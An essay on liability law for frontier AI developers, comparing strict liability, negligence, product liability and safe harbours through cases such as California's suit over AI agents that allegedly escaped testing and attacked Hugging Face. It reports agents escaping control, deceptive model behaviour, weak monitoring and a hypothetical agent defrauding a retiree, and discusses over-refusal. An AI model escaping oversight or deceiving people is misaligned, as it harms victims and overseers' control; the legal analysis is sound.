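The shared pool seems more useful than the cap. Operators pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to care how the others run their reactors. Frontier developers could set up a similar pool, with higher contributions from those that took greater risks. They would have to let outsiders compare their precautions. The cost would also be split fewer ways, because there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors.

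### Benefits that developers do not capture

The model in the earlier example would earn its developer $60 million and cause $100 million in expected harm. Suppose the public would also gain $80 million that the developer could not charge for, perhaps because other companies would build on research done with the model. Releasing it would make society $40 million better off, but a strictly liable developer would still hold it back.

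Ramakrishnan thinks a powerful objection to strict liability is that it makes developers bear all the costs of their models when they receive only part of the benefits. The objection is especially strong for general-purpose models because so many people use them in so many ways. He also points to vaccines, some of which liability has probably driven off the market despite their very large benefits to the public.

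The effect would extend to individual answers. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the information for self-harm, it would make the model refuse far too often. In the pharmacy example, a model that refused every question about doses would not have poisoned the boy, but it would have been useless to the parents it could have helped.

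Weil argues that developers can pass the cost of liability on to customers through higher prices, so releases whose benefits outweigh their risks will still go ahead. This is plausible for benefits that customers pay for, but not for benefits to everyone else. For those, he and Shavell would use subsidies. An $80 million subsidy would make the release in the example profitable again. Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could work out the right amount for a technology with so many unpredictable uses. A general subsidy also wouldn't help with the dosage question, because the developer could take the money and still make its model refuse to answer.

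However, excusing careful developers from liability is also a kind of subsidy, and it grows with the model's danger rather than its benefits. Under a negligence rule, the developer in the example avoids paying for $100 million in expected harm, whether the public gains $80 million or nothing. A court could avoid this by asking whether the release was justified overall, as Ramakrishnan says it may. But it would then have to add up the benefits of a model with thousands of uses, the same calculation he doubts a government could make when setting a subsidy.

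His objection is strongest for everyday mistakes and misuse, so it favours limiting strict liability to catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute's bill does this, but it weakens the limit by adding up harm over 12 months. A very popular model's ordinary medical mistakes could add up to 500 serious injuries in a year, and a developer worried about reaching that number might again make its model refuse too many requests.

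Another way to limit strict liability is to apply it only to models with certain abilities, but Ramakrishnan warns that the line would be hard to draw. Carrying out a cyberattack without human help seems abnormally dangerous. Finding flaws in complex software is a less clear case, because defenders also need to do it. The Institute's bill avoids this problem by basing strict liability only on the harm. But a developer whose model was merely very good at sending email could then be strictly liable if a criminal used it to spread malware that shut down a region's hospitals.

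A statute could make careful developers liable only for catastrophes linked to one of a few listed dangers, such as expert help with biological weapons or a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself. California's definition of catastrophic risk already contains such a list. With this limit, developers of email tools and medical chatbots would have less reason to hold back useful features, while those whose models could help someone make a biological weapon would have to weigh that risk before every release.

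## The case for asking whether the developer took reasonable care

Most of the harm that general-purpose models cause would fall outside a statute that made even careful developers pay for catastrophes. For that harm, American courts already have negligence law, which makes a developer pay only if it was careless.

Legal scholars have mostly considered negligence a poor rule for AI, but Ramakrishnan gives it a qualified defence. He calls general-purpose models "polymathic", because one model can work in many fields, and "protean", because it can act as an adviser, a simple tool or an agent that carries out complex plans. A rule written for one of these uses may not fit the next, whereas the negligence test, whether the developer took reasonable care, is the same for all of them. Negligence also applies before a model goes on sale. If a model escapes during a test, EU product-safety law is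 hard to apply because the developer has sold nothing, but a negligence claim doesn't require a sale.

Courts can also adapt the rule without waiting for a legislature. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that a regulator has to update its requirements before new kinds of harm occur, while a court can decide afterwards what care the circumstances called for. They think companies may also find it harder to influence many courts in different states than a single agency. If forced to choose, though, they would probably choose regulation over tort law.

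### What a victim has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage.

Everyone has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. The duty does not depend on a contract, so a developer owes it to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. In the pharmacy example, that includes the boy, who never used the model. The law imposes only limited duties to avoid causing emotional or purely financial harm.

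Breach means failing to take reasonable care. The family would have to identify something the developer did or failed to do, such as releasing the model without testing its dosage calculations.

To establish causation, the family must show that the injury resulted from that failure, not just from the model. Suppose the developer carelessly skipped a test that had a 40 per cent chance of catching the fault. Civil courts generally require proof that a claim is more likely than not to be true, and the boy would probably have been poisoned even if the developer had run the test, so the claim could fail. A developer that skips many such tests may therefore avoid paying for harm that some of them would have prevented. Under strict liability, the family would not have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the injury.

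Causation is also hard to establish when a criminal misuses the model. van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts tend to excuse a defendant if a third party's misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies have warned publicly about misuse, so they can't easily call it unforeseeable. But courts sometimes interpret foreseeability loosely to avoid a result they consider unfair. States have reached very different conclusions on whether gun makers are liable for shootings, and they may differ as much over AI.

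The last element is damage, which is why the father at the pharmacy has no claim.

### Weighing the cost of a precaution

American lawyers often explain breach with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is careless if *B < P × L*. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the right comparison is between the burden and the expected harm the precaution would prevent.

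Suppose a model's dosage errors would cause $12 million in expected harm a year. Automated tests of its unit conversions would cut that to $4 million. The developer could then go further in either of the two ways shown in the last two rows.

| Precaution | Yearly cost to the developer | Value of advice the public loses | Expected harm prevented | Careless to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test unit conversions automatically | $0.5 million | None | $8 million | Yes |
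| Also pay pharmacists to check a sample of answers | $3 million | None | $1 million | No |
| Also refuse every question about doses | $1 million | $30 million | $4 million | No |

A court should consider each added precaution separately. The tests cost $500,000 and prevent $8 million in harm. Adding the pharmacists costs another $3 million and prevents only another $1 million in harm, even though the two precautions together cost $3.5 million and prevent $9 million.

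The last row illustrates Ramakrishnan's point about benefits that developers do not capture. A strictly liable developer would refuse all dosage questions, because refusing would lose it $1 million but save it $4 million in damages. A court applying negligence can count the $30 million in lost advice as part of the burden of refusing, and find that a careful developer may keep answering. The public is better off under that rule, but the families who suffer the remaining $4 million in harm receive no compensation.

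In real cases, judges usually ask jurors what a reasonably careful person would have done, without giving them an equation, and the two sides' experts would disagree about every number in the table. The formula is more useful for showing which facts matter than for producing an answer.

### A wider duty and a malfunction rule

One of Ramakrishnan's two proposed changes to negligence law would widen the duty of care to cover financial or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

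Suppose a small business tells an AI agent to raise money quickly, and the agent invents a charity and persuades a retired teacher to transfer $40,000. A person who did this would be liable for fraud. But the teacher cannot sue the model, and the developer is not liable for fraud, because fraud requires intent and the developer did not intend to deceive anyone. She may have no claim in ordinary negligence either, because she lost only money. The wider duty would let her sue the developer, though she would still have to prove that it had been careless. The wider duty would not help her if the agent had only given her bad investment advice, because that does not resemble serious wrongdoing.

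This limit keeps the reform fairly narrow. Without it, a developer might owe a duty to everyone who lost money after relying on a wrong answer. The reform would matter most for hacking, where much of the loss is often the cost of investigating the attack and rebuilding systems.

Ramakrishnan also wants to change how victims can prove breach. Normally, if a victim has no evidence that the developer was careless, the judge can end the case before trial. Product liability law has an exception for some malfunctions. If the brakes of a new car fail on its first drive, a jury may infer a defect even if nobody can identify the faulty part. He wants a similar rule in negligence for cases where a model's behaviour closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of what people can legitimately expect of a safe model.

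Under this rule, the boy's family could show the jury the conversation in which the model treated pounds as kilograms, and the case could go ahead without any internal documents. The developer could respond with records of its tests, and the jury might well find that it had been careful. The rule largely addresses the Future of Life Institute's complaint that negligence places an impossible burden on victims.

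But the inference is weaker for AI than for brakes. A new car's brakes hardly ever fail unless they were defective, whereas even a carefully trained model makes mistakes, and a popular one answers so many questions that some mistakes will be serious. Jurors who see only the mistake may assume that the developer was careless. If most jurors assume this, the rule will work much like strict liability, and developers will face the same pressure to make their models refuse useful requests. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on how strictly judges interpret "legitimate expectations".

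### Standards, promises and common practice

A jury also needs a standard for judging the developer's conduct. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, if a company breaks a safety statute and causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent, courts often treat that as strong or even conclusive proof of negligence. Courts also give considerable weight to a failure to follow industry standards and best practices, so a voluntary standard can gain legal force even if no legislature has adopted it. If most frontier developers agreed to have outsiders test their models for cyberattack skills, a company that skipped this and released a model that attacked a hospital would have trouble defending its decision.

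A company's own safety policy can serve the same purpose. American courts usually let jurors consider a defendant's internal rules as evidence of what care was reasonable, but do not treat a breach of those rules as negligence in itself. A developer that promises to review every alert from its monitoring system has shown that it knew about the risk and thought the review was feasible, so it will struggle to argue that the review was too expensive.

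California's SB 53 adds to the pressure on large developers to take care, because it requires them to publish safety frameworks and follow them. In an early dispute reported by Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. Only the state can seek penalties under SB 53, but a victim suing for negligence could cite a broken commitment of this kind as evidence.

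If courts use a company's promises against it, the company that promises least has the least to answer for. Courts can reduce this problem by also looking at rivals' policies. If one developer keeps its most dangerous tests off the internet, that is evidence that others could have done so.

Following common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Their crews could have heard a storm warning by radio, but the tugs had no working receivers, which few tug owners supplied at the time. Judge Hand held the owner responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

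This matters in AI, where a handful of companies set common practice while competing to release models first. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) cites testimony to Congress from evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. The evaluators said that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. A developer could cite that practice in its defence, but a jury could still decide that a reasonable company would have had people monitor the tests or used stronger barriers.

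Courts generally treat compliance with regulations as a minimum rather than a complete defence, unless a legislature says otherwise, so a developer that met every requirement of SB 53 could still be negligent.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a wrong against the community as a whole. Although he does not claim negligence, his case depends on many of the questions a court would ask in a negligence case.

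The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave deceptively, removed or left out safeguards during experiments, and tested the models in an environment they could break out of. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

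Much of this argument is about foreseeability, and the state has good evidence for it. The state points out in its complaint that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues illustrated careless development with a similar case, in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm and the worm escapes from the test environment.

The allegation about missing safeguards is less damaging than it sounds, because developers sometimes need to test a model without its usual refusals to find out what it can do. A court would learn more by asking whether OpenAI's barriers and monitoring were good enough for such a dangerous test. The state holds OpenAI to its own promises on monitoring. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI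 failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state can win under it without proving the four elements of negligence. On its claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, the state must show that the company's statements were likely to deceive people, but not that anyone relied on them or lost money.

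Public nuisance is closer to negligence. The state must prove a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, and courts decide what is unreasonable partly by weighing the harm against the usefulness of the conduct. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at one private company interferes with no public right. The state would probably respond by pointing to the wider danger. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the complaint raises fears about rogue agents disrupting power grids, hospitals and banks.

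The state may also need to prove what OpenAI knew. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a nuisance case about lead paint, a California appeal court required proof that the manufacturers had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing of the danger. The state would therefore have a much stronger nuisance case if OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs and carried on than if they never noticed them, but in a negligence case either could be a failure to take reasonable care.

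Headwaters Wire reports that California is asking a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted only 80 losses of control as violations, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. The changes in practice may matter more than the money, because a judge could require particular barriers or monitoring before OpenAI runs similar tests.

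OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that since July OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

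The first of these replies is a weak legal defence, for the reason Hand gave about the tugs. It may even help the state, because a danger that every lab has identified is foreseeable. The other labs also face legal action. Four days before California sued, four non-profits filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI.

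OpenAI's later improvements do not excuse earlier carelessness, but under California's rules of evidence a plaintiff generally cannot use those improvements to prove the carelessness. The rule is meant to keep companies from being afraid to fix things. A judge could still decide that the improvements make a court order unnecessary.

The California Attorney General says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If the state is right, even an attorney general with subpoena powers has struggled to find out what went wrong, and an injured family would have far less chance of doing so. That strengthens the case for Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule.

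Other cases will test negligence more directly. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, reports that the state has asked the court to find that the company breached its duty of care to Florida consumers. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private plaintiff claims negligent design, failure to warn and "negligent undertaking", alongside strict product liability. Negligent undertaking applies when someone carelessly performs a task they took on to protect others. If courts accept the claim against an AI developer, a promise to monitor a model could create a duty as well as being evidence of what care was reasonable.

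### Would lawsuits slow software down?

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the White House in 2025, objects that open-ended litigation would slow progress in software. Software companies have been able to release products early and fix them later partly because they have seldom been held liable in tort for their mistakes. Their contracts usually limit what customers can claim, and most software failures cause only financial loss, for which negligence law seldom compensates people who have no contract with the company.

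General-purpose models would change that even under existing law, because they can give medical advice and operate machines. Negligence is also vague by design. A developer cannot know which of a thousand possible tests a jury will later consider essential, and juries in different states may disagree. If getting a weak claim dismissed costs $300,000, a hundred such claims would cost $30 million, which is a minor expense for OpenAI but enough to ruin a start-up that had done nothing wrong.

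Supporters of liability reply that regulation can be a heavier burden. Weil argues that the cost of liability rises and falls with the harm a technology does, whereas a company must comply with safety rules even if the danger turns out to be small. van der Merwe and colleagues add that frontier developers already face considerable liability risk under existing tort law, so the choice is between keeping that law and granting a special exemption. They also see some value in the threat of long and expensive litigation, because it gives companies a reason to be careful.

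Weil's reply is only partly convincing, since defendants pay lawyers even when they win. Litigation is also slow to produce the clear rules that would reduce those costs. Van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledge that a claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and that the parties settle the vast majority of viable claims before then. Developers could spend a great deal on lawsuits during the 2020s and still not know what reasonable care requires.

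Ramakrishnan's reforms would make some of this worse. Under the malfunction rule, developers could no longer get a lawsuit dismissed for lack of evidence of carelessness, which is their cheapest way out, and the wider duty would allow some claims for purely financial loss. But he confines the wider duty to conduct like fraud or hacking, where slowing a release to prevent the harm seems reasonable. Ball's objection is stronger against the part of the malfunction rule that covers ordinary mistakes. Courts could limit these drawbacks by applying that part only to physical injuries, which would still help the boy's family.

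Even with both changes, Ramakrishnan does not think negligence liability is enough. He wants government bodies or independent experts to have the power to make sure developers investigate risks, partly because the fear of being sued can discourage developers from doing so.

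## The case for treating a model as a product that can be defective

Ramakrishnan borrowed his malfunction rule from product liability. Other lawyers and some legislators would apply product liability directly. The victim would then have to show that the model was defective, but not that the developer had been careless.

The classic argument for strict product liability comes from *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.*, a 1944 California case in which a bottle broke in a waitress's hand. She could not say what the bottler had done wrong. Justice Roger Traynor thought it should pay anyway, because a manufacturer can guard against hazards that its customers cannot see, and can insure against the rest and spread the cost through its prices. California's highest court adopted his view in 1963, and most other states followed. Supporters apply the same reasoning to AI, since ordinary users cannot inspect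 a model's weights, while its developer can test the model and add the cost of injuries to the price of access.

Product liability is narrower than the strict liability Weil wants for frontier AI, because a developer would owe nothing for harm done by a model that was as safe as it should have been. A kitchen knife that cuts its owner, for example, is not defective just because it is sharp. Liability would therefore depend on what "defective" means for a model.

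### Three kinds of defect

American law recognises defects of manufacture, design and warning.

| Kind of defect | What is wrong | How it might arise in the pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The item differs from the maker's own design | A faulty server garbles some of the model's answers, including the boy's dose |
| Design | The whole product line is less safe than it should be | Every copy works out doses without a calculator and sometimes skips the conversion from pounds |
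| Warning | The maker leaves out a warning about a risk it knew of or should have known of | The developer had seen dosage errors in testing and told neither the pharmacy chain nor parents |

A maker is liable for a manufacturing defect no matter how careful it was. Such defects should be rare in software, where every copy is meant to be identical, but they do occur. In September 2025 Anthropic explained that three bugs in the systems running Claude had degraded some of its answers for weeks, and that a few answers had contained stray Thai or Chinese characters. If a bug like that had altered a dose, the family could have compared the answer with what the same model produces when it runs properly.

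Courts would probably treat a flaw that exists in every copy of a model as a design defect. A bolder argument would count anything the developer did not intend, such as the dosage error, as a manufacturing defect. If courts accepted that argument, developers would be liable for almost every serious mistake, and product liability would differ little from Weil's proposal.

Courts use two main tests to judge designs. The first asks whether the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. This test helps the boy's family, since no parent expects 2.2 times the right dose, but it gives less guidance about an AI agent loose on a company's network, because ordinary people have no settled expectations about that. The second weighs the design's risks against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer alternative. The Third Restatement requires the victim to show that a reasonable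 alternative existed, and many states do too.

California law is more favorable to victims. Under the standard jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, the family would have to show only that the design was a substantial factor in the harm. The developer would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The jury would consider the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design, but the family would not have to prove that one existed.

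Finding a safer alternative can be easy. Suppose a model answers a million questions a year about drug doses and gets 200 dangerously wrong. A version that sends every calculation to an ordinary calculator program gets 20 wrong and takes half a second longer. A jury could easily conclude that the added safety is worth the delay.

Suppose that the only alternative is to retrain the model, which also cuts the dosage errors to 20 but raises dangerous mistakes about drug interactions from 100 to 400. The retrained model would have been safer for the boy but worse for patients as a whole, with 420 dangerous answers instead of 300. Because changing a general-purpose model can affect how it behaves in unrelated fields, the victim's expert may have to test the alternative across many uses, and may need the developer's weights and computers to do so. Earlier versions and rival models offer cheaper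 evidence. If last year's model converted pounds correctly, the developer can hardly say that correct conversion was impossible.

Ramakrishnan points out that this weighing of risks and benefits is very close to the test for negligence. The main advantage for a victim in California is that the developer carries the burden of proof.

A general warning that a model can make mistakes is true, but it wouldn't lead a parent to check the units in an answer. A specific warning could, and a victim can argue that the developer should have given one. The victim must show that the developer knew or should have known of the fault, and that a warning would have changed what happened. Some courts make the second point easier to prove by presuming that people heed adequate warnings. But nobody could list every fault of a model with thousands of uses, and few people would read the list.

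### The chatbot cases

The first major ruling on a chatbot came in 2025 from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. She sued the app's maker, its founders and Google.

The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product. In her May 2025 order, Judge Anne Conway accepted that courts do not generally treat words and ideas as products. But Garcia had also complained about the app's design, saying that it did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms. The judge let the product claims proceed so far as they arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas expressed within it. She also allowed a claim for failure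 to warn, because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known the danger. The defendants also argued that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment, but the judge was not prepared to hold that it was at that stage.

The judge's treatment of Google matters to any developer whose model runs inside another company's product. Garcia alleged that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The judge said the app's use of technology similar to what Google had made public would not be enough. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed its own AI technology and had taken a substantial part in integrating it, and the judge found that enough for the claim to proceed.

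The order has limited authority. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and in July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal early, as *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) records. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so neither a jury nor an appeals court tested her reasoning. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman had warned that interim wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

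The line between an app's design and its ideas is also hard to apply. The boy's family could base their claim on the words that gave the wrong dose or on a design that let the model do arithmetic without a calculator, and their lawyers would choose the design. Lawyers can redescribe most harmful answers as design defects, and if courts always let them, the exception for ideas will protect very little.

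*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, raises the same questions in California's courts. Matthew and Maria Raine blame ChatGPT for the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. OpenAI denies liability and says Adam was already mentally ill.

In February 2026 a court order grouped twelve such cases for joint handling in San Francisco (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). In April a judge refused to pause a related federal suit over a murder-suicide, but he did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot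 role won't be halted*, 2026).

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 complaints against it on 13 and 14 October, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and they can try to prove this without settling what counts as a product.

OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app is one. In 2023 a California trial court held that social media platforms are not products, but let negligence claims against them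 continue. If the San Francisco court took the same view of ChatGPT, the Raines would lose their strict liability claims but keep their negligence claims.

### The new European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes software a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. American courts are still arguing about whether software is one. According to the directive's preamble, providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Products placed on the market earlier stay under a 1985 directive that does not mention software.

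A product is defective under the new directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people will foreseeably use the product and whether it can keep learning after release. The victim does not have to propose a safer design.

If the pharmacy were in Dublin, the boy's family would begin with a record of the conversation. Once they had made their claim plausible, the court could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its dosage tests, with protection for trade secrets. The court would then presume that the model was defective in any of these situations:

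- The developer failed to disclose the evidence.
- The model did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

If the model was defective and the injury was typical of that defect, the court would also presume that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity still made proof excessively difficult, the family would need to show only that the model was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the injury. The developer could rebut any of these presumptions.

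The presumption about safety requirements will be less useful at first than the directive's drafters probably expected, because a company cannot breach the AI Act's postponed high-risk rules until they apply to it.

The preamble also says that information is not a product, which could weaken claims by victims of bad advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer might argue that a wrong dose is also only information. The family has a good reply, because the software itself produced the wrong figure, while the newspaper only printed the columnist's mistake. Still, European courts will have to make much the same distinction as Judge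 Conway did in Florida.

The rules on updates fit AI models well. Manufacturers can ordinarily defend themselves by showing that a product was sound when they released it. The directive removes that defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, and supplying the update was within the manufacturer's control. Suppose a developer changes the model behind the pharmacy's chat service in March and the dosage error first appears in April. The developer could not avoid liability by showing that the original model converted pounds correctly. A developer that releases downloadable weights is in a stronger position, because it cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

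Developers are still not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge, while they controlled the product, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may exclude this defence for some products. The defence would not cover an arithmetic error that a simple test could reveal, but it might cover a model failure that no known test could detect. Strict liability of the kind Weil proposes would make the developer pay in that case too.

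The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. Only individuals can claim under it, so Hugging Face could not have used it after the July break-in.

A separate AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of those claims. It would have covered lawsuits over carelessness under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could sometimes have presumed that a proven fault led to the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Critics had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules made the directive unnecessary. That is reasonable in the poisoned boy's case, but a job applicant whom an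 AI system rejects unfairly has no claim under the product rules and must rely on discrimination law or each country's ordinary fault rules.

### Two American bills

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would classify AI systems as products in federal law and let victims, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general sue developers over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken express promises. It would also restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability and let states adopt stronger protections for victims.

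The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill for state legislatures. Unlike the Institute's bill on catastrophes, it sets no minimum amount of harm, so a single injured family could sue under it. The bill would treat both a frontier model and its outputs as products, even if the developer supplied the model as an online service. Developers therefore could not rely on the distinction between an app and the ideas it expresses. But a state law cannot override the First Amendment, and developers would surely argue that some outputs are protected speech.

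The bill keeps the existing tests for defects and adds factors for courts to consider, including whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time, how well the developer guarded against theft and misuse, and whether it tested the model adequately before release. Developers would have to keep records of these matters for at least six years, and a court could infer that any missing records would have counted against the developer. Anyone who substantially altered the model in an unforeseeable way would replace the developer as manufacturer for harm caused by the alteration.

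Many of these factors concern what the developer did, so a family that chose product liability to avoid arguing about the company's conduct could still end up arguing about its testing and security. But the rule on records would make that argument easier to win than under ordinary negligence law.

### Harm without a sale

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that product liability covers only products that someone has sold or commercially distributed. If a thief steals badly protected weights and uses the model to kill people, the developer has sold nothing. The same is true if the developer lends a copy to an outside tester without checking that the tester can keep it safe. He also imagines a company using an unreleased model to sell subscriptions on message boards. The model encourages a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. The brother has no product claim, because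 the company distributed other models but not that one.

Product liability applies less clearly to free releases. A company that publishes a model's weights to draw customers to its paid services may count as a commercial distributor, but one with no commercial motive almost certainly does not. Negligence law can apply in all these situations. The European directive has similar gaps. It exempts manufacturers that never put the product on the market or into service, and free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

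Legislators could extend product liability to non-commercial releases, but Ramakrishnan warns that a hobbyist who put a free model into a free app could then be liable for a defect in the model, because product liability normally reaches everyone in the chain of distribution. Legislation might also fail to reach these releases. The Institute's bill counts poor protection of weights as evidence of a defect, but it works through each state's product liability law, so a court might still require a sale.

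He also thinks focusing on a product's design could mislead juries. Suppose a developer's staff ignore alerts that a customer is using the model to plan an attack. A better design for the model may not exist, and the useful question is what the staff should have done. He accepts that product liability could supplement negligence, and is open to a strict rule for extreme behaviour such as endorsing a user's plainly psychotic delusions.

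Ramakrishnan calls Catherine Sharkey probably the most prominent defender of product liability for AI. But in *Untangling AI Liability*, she and Kenneth Abraham argue that treating all AI as a product would usually be unworkable, as would treating all of it as a service. Instead of a single rule, they would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation, depending on the use and the kind of harm. They are less troubled than many scholars by the opacity of AI models, because a court can judge whether a design was defective or conduct was reasonable without reconstructing how the model reached its answer.

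Under this approach, a court might treat the dosage error as a design defect and the theft of weights as a matter of negligence. If a chatbot falsely accused someone of a crime, defamation law would apply. This fits the cases better than applying product law to all three. It also partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry that a rule made for one use of a model will not suit the next, since by trial the court knows which use caused the harm. The developer does not know that when it decides what precautions to take, so it would have to prepare for several rules at once. It already has to do so, because victims can plead product liability and negligence together, as the Raines have.

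## The case for protecting developers who publish their safety tests

A developer may face negligence, product liability and strict liability claims over the same accident, so it cannot know when it releases a model whether it has done enough to avoid liability. A safe harbour would set out in advance the steps that are enough, such as testing for certain dangers and publishing the results.

Suppose terrorists use a model to plan an attack in a way no tester had thought of and cause $20 billion in damage. The developer had tested the model thoroughly, so under negligence law it should win. But the jurors know how badly things turned out, and the victims' lawyers can show them every email in which an engineer expressed a doubt. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the jury wrongly finds the developer careless, the developer's expected cost is $1 billion. A cautious company might hold back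 a useful model for that reason alone.

In return for the protection, the public would see a developer's safety tests when the model came out, and outside researchers could point out what was missing. Courts usually see such tests only after someone has been hurt. Developers would also have less reason to avoid tests whose results a plaintiff might later use against them. Supporters can add that victims of the worst catastrophes would give up little, because a bankrupt developer could not pay most of them anyway.

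How good this bargain is depends on what a developer has to do to earn the protection.

### Illinois's SB 3444

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. The bill would free developers from liability for "critical harms". A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model causes or "materially" enables. The harm must come either from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million worth of computing.

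The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make even careful developers pay for nearly the same disasters. Smaller harms would stay under ordinary law, so the poisoned boy's family could still sue. But the threshold has the strange effect that a developer could owe less for causing more deaths. Suppose a developer carelessly skips a test, and its agent, acting alone, attacks a hospital network and kills patients. At $5 million per death, the developer could owe $495 million if 99 patients died, but might owe nothing if 100 did.

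The argument about bankrupt developers is also weak when the shield starts at $1 billion. Investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion in May 2026, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, so it could probably raise enough to pay for a disaster that cost many times $1 billion.

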